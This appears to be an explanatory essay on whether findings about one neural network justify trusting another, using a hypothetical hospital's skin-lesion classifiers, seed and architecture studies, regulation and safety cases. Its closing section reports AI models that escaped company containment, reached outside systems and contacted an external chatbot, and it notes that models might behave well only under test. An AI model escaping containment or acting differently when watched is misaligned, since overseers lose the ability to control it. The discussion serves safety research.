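Fu and colleagues changed the training text to find out where the usable last digit comes from. When they replaced every number with a random one, drawn with the usual frequencies, the spikes survived but the Transformer's κ fell to chance. κ fell from 85% to 29% when they replaced each text's numbers with a run of numbers from other documents, and to 41% when they kept the original text but let the model see only two tokens at a time. So the model learns the spikes from the number frequencies alone, but it needs the surrounding words and numbers to learn a usable last digit.

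Small changes in design also affected κ. Adding residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, raised the LSTM's κ from about 0% to 39%. An auditor who knew only that the two versions had the same training data and similar spikes would have missed this difference.

Training networks directly on arithmetic can make them more alike or less alike. In one experiment, networks learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry, and networks trained with either method learned the last digits nearly perfectly. In another experiment, every sum fitted into one token, so the networks did not have to add modulo 1,000. Their representations varied with the training method and the seed. With AdamW, the network from one seed learned to add new pairs of numbers, but the network from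 the other seed never did.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a doubt about the Platonic hypothesis by questioning whether anyone can say what a network represents without looking at a task. These results support that doubt, because the LSTM and the Transformer have the same periods in their embeddings, but a simple probe can read the last digit only from the Transformer's.

### How the data can produce a shared shape

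Sometimes the training data explain why different models learn the same representation. Fu and colleagues describe work by Karkada and colleagues (2026) on the looping curves that language models form for months, years and places. Karkada and colleagues found similar curves in word2vec, a much simpler way to represent words, and traced them to a symmetry in how often words occur together.

Months make a good example. Suppose the number of texts that mention two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that January and March occur together as often as June and August. A table of these counts stays the same if every month moves along by one place. The basic patterns in such a table are waves that run round the year. If neighbouring months occur together most often, the strongest pair of waves after the constant one will usually be the slowest, which places month m at

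(cos(30m°), sin(30m°))

A method that compresses the table by keeping its strongest patterns will place the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock face, whatever the method's architecture.

This is a small example of the theory of data that critics of learning mechanics ask for. It explains why different models share a representation and suggests when they might not. The records of a shop that does most of its business in December would lack this symmetry, so a model trained on them might not represent the months as a neat circle. The hospital has no such theory for photographs.

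### Comparing a Transformer with Mamba

Representations show what information a network has available, but researchers need to study circuits to learn how it uses that information. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared both in two language models trained on the same text, Pythia-160M, which is a Transformer, and Mamba-130M. Mamba has no attention heads. It carries a running summary of the text from token to token and mixes each token with the few before it.

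The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split each layer's activity into 24,576 features. They ran a million tokens of text through the Pythia and Mamba models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own. They made the same comparison between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model.

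| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Two Pythia models from different seeds | 0.76 |
| Two sets of autoencoders on one Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture reduced the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. For over 60% of Pythia features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model. The 0.81 came from comparing autoencoders trained on the same language model, so much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders.

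Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its match around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. But single units in one architecture had almost no counterparts in the other.

The best matches were mostly simple features, though. More than 30% of Pythia features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but these typically responded to one token, such as a punctuation mark or part of a word. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. In many of these pairs, the two features seemed to share a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use findings about one model as grounds for trusting another, because important judgements are more likely to depend on complex features than on simple ones.

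Wang and colleagues also compared circuits for continuing a repeated sequence. For example, if "A B" appears earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the model should predict "B". In a Transformer, one attention head adds information at the position of the first "B" that "A" came before it. At the second "A", another head uses this information to locate the "B" and copy it.

By patching activity in Mamba, they found that layer 17 performs most of this computation. The layer combines "A" and "B" and stores the result in its running summary, where the model can retrieve it at the second "A". But Mamba combines them at the token after "B", one place later than the Transformer. They saw the same delay in early work on the John-and-Mary task and don't know why it occurs.

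They conclude that the two models use the same algorithm. That is a reasonable description, but they compared the circuits by inspection and didn't measure how similar they were. They also didn't test whether the delay leads to different errors. Such errors might appear on the sequence "A B A", where Mamba has to store the pair and use it at the same token.

### What would justify carrying trust from one model to another

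If the hospital has tested A at the new clinic, a high similarity score between A and B would not be enough to show that it can rely on B there too. Even if the two networks' last representations were identical, each network has its own output layer, which could use them differently. Both networks could represent ink and outline in the same way, while A's output layer gave ink a weight of zero and B's gave it a large one.

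Researchers have shown most convincingly that networks agree about broad groups of inputs, but this agreement justifies very little trust in their predictions. It means that B probably separates the same general kinds of photograph as A. Networks agree less about fine details, which may be what distinguishes a dangerous melanoma from a harmless mole. Shared features are more useful because researchers can use them to decide what to check, although they still have to find out whether each network uses those features.

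Swapping parts between networks tests whether those parts can do the same job. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports such a test on networks that predict how a scene will change. Some of the better predictors had interchangeable parts, although the architecture limited how alike the networks became. If part of B could replace part of A without changing A's answers, that would be stronger evidence that the parts do the same job than a similarity score. But the swap would have to work on photographs like those from the new clinic, since parts that are interchangeable on familiar photographs may not be on others.

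A shared circuit could justify extending trust from one network to another if interventions had the same effects in both, and if those interventions covered whatever is different at the new clinic. Researchers have shown something like this for a few simple behaviours, such as repeating a sequence, but not for anything as complicated as a diagnosis.

The hospital can run part of this test without looking inside either network, by editing the ink in old photographs again and comparing how A's and B's answers change. If they change in the same way, what the hospital has learned about A's response to ink probably holds for B too. The hospital would need a separate comparison for the new camera.

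## Deciding what carries over from the networks studied to a new one

Suppose the hospital has studied network A closely and found that its answers don't depend on the ink. Its supplier now offers a third network, C, with A's architecture and training photographs but a different seed. The hospital can decide in five steps how much of what it knows about A applies to C:

1. Name the reference class, which is the set of networks that the finding is meant to cover. Here it could be every network that the supplier's training procedure might produce from these photographs.
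2. State the respect in which C should match A, such as giving the same answer when someone erases the ink.
3. Draw networks at random from the class.
4. Test whether they match, and test C as well if the test is cheap enough.
5. List what the hospital must measure afresh on C even if everything matches.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium, in a copy trained from another seed, or earlier in the same training run.

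### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, relates this problem to an old distinction between "idiographic" research, which describes one case, and "nomothetic" research, which looks for general laws. A list of the attention heads in a circuit may be enough for someone who only wants to describe GPT-2, but anyone who wants to learn about language models in general also has to say which other models should have the circuit and what would count as having it.

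The same list of heads won't do for other models. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model link nouns to their adjectives. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this in a retrained copy. Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty, since no two brains are identical, and they compare cells by their genes, connections and firing patterns instead. Trott proposes five respects in which circuits might correspond:

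- Function: removing the circuit changes both networks' behaviour in the same way.
- Position: the circuits are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Development: the circuits appear at about the same point in training.
- Relations: the circuits connect to other parts in the same way. For example, a head that copies repeated text may always rely on a head that attends to the previous token.
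- Place in weight space: the weights that form the circuits have a similar geometric arrangement.

Two circuits need only match in function to do the same job. If they also match in the other respects, it is more likely that researchers have found the same thing twice.

Trott examined how a very simple kind of attention head, one that attends to the previous token, develops during training and where it appears in the network. The study used 36 networks from the Pythia family, made up of nine training runs with different seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At 16 points in training, Trott gave each network sentences from ten English stories and measured the average share of attention that each head directed from a token to the one before it. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8 on that sentence.

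In all four model sizes, the highest score rose sharply around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. But the heads were in different places in different networks. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

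The timing is approximate because the saved copies nearest the rise come from steps 512 and 1,000, and any differences in timing between those steps would not show. Trott also identified the heads by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to the model's answers. The results give good reason to expect a tenth seed to develop such a head at about the same time, but they don't show that it would have the same function.

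Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that an intervention is evidence of its effect only on the inputs tested. For example, a change to a chatbot's internal activity that makes it refuse more requests may not work on new kinds of prompt. They want researchers to state which quantity their claim is about, which interventions would measure it, and which rival explanations their evidence cannot distinguish.

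### How many networks to examine

Suppose the hospital examines n networks from the class and finds the mechanism in all of them. If a share q of the class lacks it, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest share that the hospital cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Networks examined, all with the mechanism | Share of the class that could still lack it |
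|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Even if all nine seeds of one Pythia model have a mechanism, more than a quarter of the networks that the same training procedure could produce might lack it. Reducing that possible share to below 5% takes 59 networks that all have the mechanism, or 93 if one of them lacks it.

The calculation assumes random draws. For the narrow class that includes A and C, the supplier can produce these by training 59 networks from random seeds, which is affordable for a small image network but not for a leading language model. For a class such as "all image classifiers", nobody can draw at random, because existing networks are not a random sample of all possible ones. Trott notes that companies and researchers build models for their own purposes, and compares the problem to one in cognitive science, which has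 long relied too much on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. The 36 Pythia networks share one training set and one family of architectures, so they may provide little more evidence about other companies' models than a single network would.

### Comparing two networks without explaining either

To test whether networks share an algorithm, Sun and Toneva first define an interpretation as a description of a network's algorithm at a chosen level of detail. An implementation is any network that carries out the described algorithm. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

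Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva generate some by altering the two networks they want to compare:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly a linear transformation turns the representations of one into those of the other.
3. Check whether a variant of the first network is closer to its sibling than to a variant of the second network. Make the same check for the second network.
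4. Repeat many times, and let p be the share of checks in which the sibling was closer.

score = 1 − |2p − 1|

If the two networks share an interpretation, the sibling should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the sibling is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. On the John-and-Mary task, they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits earlier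 studies, which had found different circuits in the two families.

Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. GPT-2 predicting ordinary text scored 0.48 against GPT-2 labelling parts of speech, a different task. If A and C scored 0.45, the hospital would not know whether they shared anything it cared about.

Sun and Toneva also prove two limits on the distance between interpretations:

distance ≤ k₁ + k₂ + r + e + 2w

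distance ≥ (r − e) / (L + 1)

Here r is the distance between the two networks' representations. Each k is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, so it tends to be larger for vaguer interpretations. The term e covers both how much the networks' outputs on the task differ and how far the relationship between representations and outputs is from linear. The term w is the error in recovering a circuit's activity from the representations, and L measures how sharply representations can change when a circuit changes.

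With invented values of 0.3 for each k, 0.1 for e, 0 for w and 1 for L, two networks with identical representations (r = 0) could still have interpretations 0.7 apart. If r were 0.9, the interpretations would be at least 0.4 apart. In a case like this, the proof is more useful for showing that two networks differ than for showing that they are the same. It also covers only the task's inputs.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

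D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that had similar accuracy on ordinary photographs but not on pixelated ones. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks with about the same held-out accuracy. One of their illustrations is a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 5. Early case counts fit both pairs of values equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair and 15% with the second.

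Training on far more data did not remove underspecification in image networks. D'Amour and colleagues also made 30 copies of a larger network that had first learned from 300 million images. The copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on low-contrast versions.

Two of their medical tests resemble the hospital's situation. In one, they trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth. In the other, they trained ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions, and the copies' accuracy on patients with one of the darker skin types varied more than chance would easily explain. The evidence for this second result is weak, with a p-value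 of 0.03 for one of four skin types tested.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six copies of a speech recogniser that differ only in their random seed. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like their training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. Common Voice is harder, which explains part of the increase. But relative to the average error, the spread was still about four times as large as on difficult recordings from the same source as the training data.

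Even a property proved for one set of test cases may not hold for another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks trained from different random seeds by how robust they provably are to small changes in test images. For handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

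Variation between seeds also makes it harder to show that one design is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a statistical test used in medical imaging. The test then requires stronger evidence to claim that one model outperforms another.

Looking inside a network can sometimes show how it will handle unfamiliar inputs. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires them to nest properly. Only the counting rule accepts "())(". All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but on strings where the rules disagree, some followed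 the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few used only the first bracket.

Some networks had attention heads that, on familiar strings, picked out the places where nesting breaks down. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. Yet when Li and colleagues forced all the heads to attend evenly to everything, networks with one type of these heads followed the rule more closely, so heads of that type had been working against the rule even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it.

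Like Shin and Kim's detector of doubtful answers, this result is evidence against the first step of the argument for studying each network separately. But Li and colleagues had to train hundreds of networks and test them on the new strings to establish that the heads were a reliable sign. A quarter of the heads of one type also changed what they attended to on those strings.

A network may also store its information in different places depending on its random seed. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine seeds of Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed described another seed's activity worse than guessing the average. After McCann fitted a rotation between the two networks' activity, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on the original. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activity to change its output, had the opposite effect in another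 seed unless McCann rotated them first. McCann describes the rotations as random, which should leave the two networks' features pointing in unrelated directions, but puzzlingly also reports that 98% of features matched before any rotation. The result needs replication, but it is a reason to check a detector on each new network before relying on it.

For C, the hospital's list might look like this:

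| What the hospital knows about A | What it should do for C |
|---|---|
| Average error on photographs from the usual clinics | Measure it on held-out photographs and expect a similar figure |
| A's answers don't depend on the ink | Erase the ink in old photographs and see whether C's answers change |
| Which units respond to a lesion's outline | Find them again |
| Error with the new camera, and for each skin type | Measure it on labelled photographs, because A's figures may be a poor guide |

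### Whether cheap analysis would make this unnecessary

If an AI agent could explain any network quickly and cheaply, the hospital could have it examine C without thinking about reference classes. Trott gives two replies to this objection. First, a theory of which findings generalise would explain what makes networks alike or different, and having one would itself be a sign of scientific progress. Second, researchers with explanations of thousands of networks would also need concepts for describing how those explanations agree and differ. These are good reasons for scientists to want such a theory, but someone who only has to judge C could accept both and still not need one.

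A more practical reply is that the agents are not yet reliable enough. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent that observes a part of a circuit, proposes what it does and tests the proposal by intervening. They tried it with four language models on 84 small circuits with known answers, containing 163 parts in all. The best scores, from two different models, were 79% for classifying a part's role and 83% for describing the whole task. The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses, but then planned incomplete tests or wrote code that failed. When the researchers gave 31 of the circuits to a general coding agent without this fixed procedure, it intervened on only 15. For four circuits, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

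Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The agent described eight of the ten parts correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, six with GPT-5.4 and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have replaced all three, and better coding may fix many of these failures. But the researchers gave the agent the circuit, so these results don't show whether it could have found the circuit itself.

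Better models alone won't solve the problem of checking the agents' answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those published by experts. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but its underlying model could reproduce the published John-and-Mary circuit from memory, including the role of each head. The experts weren't always right either. They had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples. The agent's results also varied considerably from run to run.

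Haklay and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't need an expert's answer for comparison. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The check can show whether an agent has grouped the right heads together, but not whether it has described their function correctly.

One analysis may not even explain all of a single network's behavior. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one version of a task worked on another version in fewer than half of the pairs tested. An agent that had explained how C judges photographs from the old camera might have to start again for photographs from the new camera, and someone would have to know that the camera mattered to realize this.

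Relying on an agent also means relying on a finding about other networks. The hospital would trust the agent's report on C because the agent had been right about the circuits used to test it. Those circuits are also a sample, mostly small networks that do tasks such as counting and sorting, and a skin lesion classifier is well outside that class. Agents could still make it easier to learn about networks in general. If examining a network becomes easy, most of the work of studying 59 networks will be training them.

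## Holding networks that work differently to one standard

The hospital now has three networks to judge. A uses a lesion's colour and outline, and B uses ink. Suppose that C, the retrained copy of A, uses colour and texture, and that all three get 200 of the 10,000 held-out photographs wrong. The last step of the argument for studying every network separately is that nobody can trust such networks uniformly. Whether that is right depends on what a uniform standard must require.

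### Three things a common standard could demand

A standard could require every network to use the same mechanism. If A is the approved model, the hospital rejects B, which seems right, but it also rejects C, even though texture may be as good a clue as outline. Matching the approved model isn't a virtue in itself either, because if the hospital had approved B first, it would have to accept every other network that relies on the ink. Whether two networks match also depends on how finely their mechanisms are described. A and C match if "goes by the lesion itself" is enough, but probably don't if the same units have to carry out the computation.

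A standard could instead require the same measured performance, such as an error of at most 3% on held-out photographs. All three networks pass. This standard is easy to apply and needs no theory, but a lot depends on which measure of performance the hospital picks. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs show melanomas, and surgeons have marked 900 of those and 100 harmless moles with ink. If B relied only on the ink, it would miss 100 melanomas and raise 100 false alarms, which accounts for its 200 errors. If the hospital erased the ink, B would classify every lesion as benign. Its accuracy would fall only from 98% to 90%, but it would miss all 1,000 melanomas.

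The remaining option is to put the same questions to every network and accept different kinds of evidence in reply. The hospital might ask:

- How often does the network miss a melanoma at the clinics that will use it?
- Which clues in the training photographs could be absent or misleading in use, and what happens to the answers without them?
- How likely is a severe failure, and who would notice one?
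- Which later changes would make these answers out of date?

A's supplier might answer the question about clues with a tested explanation of A's circuits, while C's supplier might use results on edited photographs. For some small networks, formal verification could answer part of the question. B fails on this question whatever evidence its supplier brings. B is also of little use, because the ink records a surgeon's suspicion and B's output mostly repeats that suspicion.

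| Standard | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism as A | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| At most 3% error on held-out photographs | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Same questions, with evidence for each network | Accept if the evidence is good | Reject | Accept if the evidence is good |

Assessing networks with a list of questions takes more judgement than comparing scores. Two assessors may weigh the same evidence differently, and a supplier can choose the kind of evidence that makes its network look best. The list also has to include the right questions.

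### Whether trust requires understanding

Philosophers disagree about how much people need to know about how a system works before believing its results. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek discuss computer simulations, which take too many steps for a person to check. They argue that researchers are still justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives true results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. They borrow the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of a reliable espresso machine, whose next cup will probably be good.

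Since nobody can establish reliability by checking every step, they name four other sources for it:

- verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree
- the record of past successes and failures with the same techniques
- expert knowledge.

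Only some of this applies to the hospital. Testing B on held-out data is a kind of validation, but B can't be verified because nobody wrote down the rule it was supposed to follow. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence than agreement between simulations. Durán and Formanek give the example of two epidemic models with very different designs that agreed closely on when an epidemic would peak. Two networks trained on the same photographs, however, might agree because both learned to use the ink.

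Durán has since extended the view from simulations to algorithms in general, as an alternative to justifying them by showing how they work inside. The view inherits reliabilism's old difficulty of saying which process has to be reliable. When B calls an unmarked melanoma benign, the process can be described as B classifying photographs from the usual clinics, which is right 98% of the time, or as B classifying unmarked melanomas, which in the example above is never right. Choosing between these descriptions is the reference class problem again, and a record of successes doesn't determine which one to use.

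Another objection is that a reliable process can still make rare but intolerable mistakes, as when a face-recognition system that is nearly always right makes an error that leads to an innocent person's imprisonment. A reliabilist can fairly reply that one mistake doesn't make a process unreliable. But the prisoner and the hospital care about more than reliability, and the chance of a severe failure needs separate evidence.

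Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can learn about the world from a model they can't see into if they have evidence connecting the model to its subject. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and compares three equally opaque networks. One recognises melanomas, and doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Another predicts diseases from patients' records, where the connection is less well established. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs and picks up grooming habits and conventions for profile pictures, so it reveals very little about the origins of sexual orientation.

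The comparison is persuasive, but B fits it poorly, because dermatologists' knowledge connects the look of a mole to cancer and B doesn't go by the look of the mole. To know whether that knowledge supports a network's answers, the hospital has to know roughly which clues the network uses. Sullivan partly allows for this. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer, can show that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Sullivan later restated the problem as being about the higher-level features a model relies on and their connection to the target, not the model's inner details. On that reading, the view requires some knowledge of mechanism, though much less than a list of circuits.

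Critics reply that this still overestimates how much anyone knows about deep networks. Sullivan points out that a climate scientist can use a program that computes factorials without knowing how it does so. But the scientist knows exactly what a factorial is, whereas nobody has a comparable description of what a network should answer for each of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Saliency maps don't provide one, since each covers only one image and some popular kinds barely change when researchers scramble the network's weights. If nobody knows why a network predicts well, it may be doing so for the wrong reasons, and then scientists can't use it to explain what it predicts.

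The critics accept that researchers might understand one network without a general theory. They still expect a general explanation because so many networks do well. They hope that proofs of good worst-case performance would rule out most reliance on misleading clues. The bounds computed so far don't rule this out, because B could meet one by using the ink.

Much of this dispute is about explaining melanoma, but the hospital only wants to detect it, and a network can help with that without teaching anyone why melanomas look as they do. The critics' argument still matters to the hospital because a network that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons may stop giving them. Nguyen similarly distinguishes epistemic rigor, which aims at scientific understanding, from operational rigor, which aims at reliable performance, and argues that modern deep learning has put operational rigor first.

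Later work has brought the two sides somewhat closer. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that when a mistake would do more harm, a model needs both stronger outside validation and more transparency. So a network that sorts holiday photographs could pass with evidence that wouldn't be enough for one that diagnoses cancer. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's analogy between machine learning models and simple "toy" models, and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without deriving them from underlying causes. If that comparison is better, B's good fit to the usual clinics is a reason to rely on it there, but not much of a reason to rely on it elsewhere. *Grounds for Trust* also left open who has to do the checking. *Responsible Assessment of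 Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people with a stake in a system, including the public, can't simply assume its results are correct, because errors may have serious moral and legal consequences.

### The comparison with medicines

Doctors already trust many things whose workings they don't understand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved metformin for diabetes in 1994 based on clinical trials, and researchers still debate how it lowers blood sugar. Regulators judge drugs with entirely different mechanisms by one standard, which is whether each drug does more good than harm for the patients it is meant to treat. If that is acceptable for drugs, differences in mechanism alone don't rule out a common standard for networks.

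The hospital's test is much weaker evidence than a drug trial, though, because a trial measures what happens to patients. An equivalent trial of A would randomly assign patients to doctors with or without the network and compare the patients' health afterwards. A score of 98% on stored photographs is more like a promising laboratory result, which comes earlier in the process.

A drug's mechanism can also become important after approval. Terfenadine, an allergy drug, reached the US market in 1985 and turned out to cause dangerous, sometimes fatal heart rhythms in some patients who also took certain other medicines, such as the antifungal drug ketoconazole. Researchers found that ketoconazole blocks the enzyme that breaks terfenadine down, and that at high concentrations terfenadine blocks a channel that heart cells need to reset between beats. The manufacturer stopped selling it in the US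 in 1998. Because they understand how terfenadine failed, regulators now expect companies to check whether new drugs, including those unrelated to allergies, disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way. Similarly, the discovery that one network relied on ink can lead people to check whether other skin classifiers do too.

The comparison no longer holds when someone retrains the network. Every metformin tablet contains the same molecule, which chemists can confirm, so a trial of last year's tablets is evidence about this year's. A company that sells a generic version can usually avoid repeating the trials by showing that its tablets deliver the same active ingredient to the blood in about the same amount and at about the same speed. Exact copies of A's file are like those tablets, so the hospital could install them on 50 computers without testing the network 50 times, but C is more like a new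 molecule for the same disease.

Medicines made in living cells are a closer match, because a change in the manufacturing process can change the product. Companies compare the old and new versions in the laboratory and run further trials if the comparison leaves doubt. Biochemists know fairly well which properties of a protein to compare, but nobody has a similar list of properties that, if A and C shared them, would ensure they behave alike with a new camera.

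### What regulators ask about each model

Three sets of rules show how regulators separate general requirements from evidence about a particular model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies one list of requirements to all "high-risk" systems, which would normally include a network that diagnoses skin cancer. The provider has to manage risks, use suitably representative data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no figure for accuracy, so the provider has to justify one for the system's purpose.

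A 2022 law lets manufacturers of medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA, which issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. A's supplier could propose to retrain A on photographs from the new camera and release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of melanomas in a fresh test set. If the FDA authorises the plan, the supplier can release versions that follow it without a new application for each.

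The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning for aircraft and air traffic systems. It gives detailed technical guidance but is not legally binding. Applicants who follow it should define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, provide generalization bounds, test the model's stability and monitor whether its inputs stay within the defined conditions.

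| Rules | Do they ask for a mechanism? | What must a retrained model prove again? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | They ask for the system's "general logic" and enough transparency for users to interpret its output, but not explicitly for features or circuits | Everything in a new assessment, if the change was unplanned and affects compliance, or if it alters the intended purpose |
| FDA change plans | No. The plan centres on data, retraining and performance | That it passes the tests in the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application |
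| EASA concept paper | Partly. Applicants should work out who needs explanations and provide suitable methods | That the changed design still complies, so far as the change affects it |

None of these rules requires two models to work in the same way, and none treats a single accuracy score as sufficient. They come closest to a common set of questions for every model. Their weak point is the wording about explanation. B's supplier could truthfully describe its general logic as "a convolutional network trained to separate benign from malignant lesions" without mentioning the ink. A test with the ink erased would be more informative, and the supplier could include one in an FDA plan, but only after somebody had thought of it.

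The FDA's approach is the most practical for retraining because it makes the company choose its tests before it sees the new network's results. Each new network still needs testing, but the argument over which tests are good enough happens earlier.

### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that people can defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

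These arguments require different amounts of knowledge about how a model works. Developers can support a claim that a model is unable to do something by testing its abilities, and a claim that their controls work by trying to break them. Trustworthiness is harder to show from behaviour alone, because a capable model might behave well only when it recognises a test. An explanation of how the model works would therefore be most valuable for showing trustworthiness.

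*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most advanced models. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

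卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines require each case to cover training for good behaviour, containment and monitoring. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If a new flaw undermines the case, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan to pause all affected training. This applies a common standard to evidence that is particular to each run, and the dissenting report partly addresses the worry that a supplier will pick flattering evidence. But the people who write, attack and approve the case all work for the same company, so it also matters that the guidelines give auditors enough access to check the claims.

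OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) applies similar thinking to every stage of a model's development and use. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the three stages as research, use by staff and release to customers. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't think anyone can yet count on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm.

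Containment is attractive because it could work on a model that nobody understands, but it has failed. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped the company's isolation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On September 20 another model used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

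A safety case would have included the premise that the model cannot reach the internet, and the September incident would have refuted it. Evidence about the containment system carries over to the next model more easily than evidence about how a model behaves, but it carries over only if the next model is no better at finding gaps in the containment.
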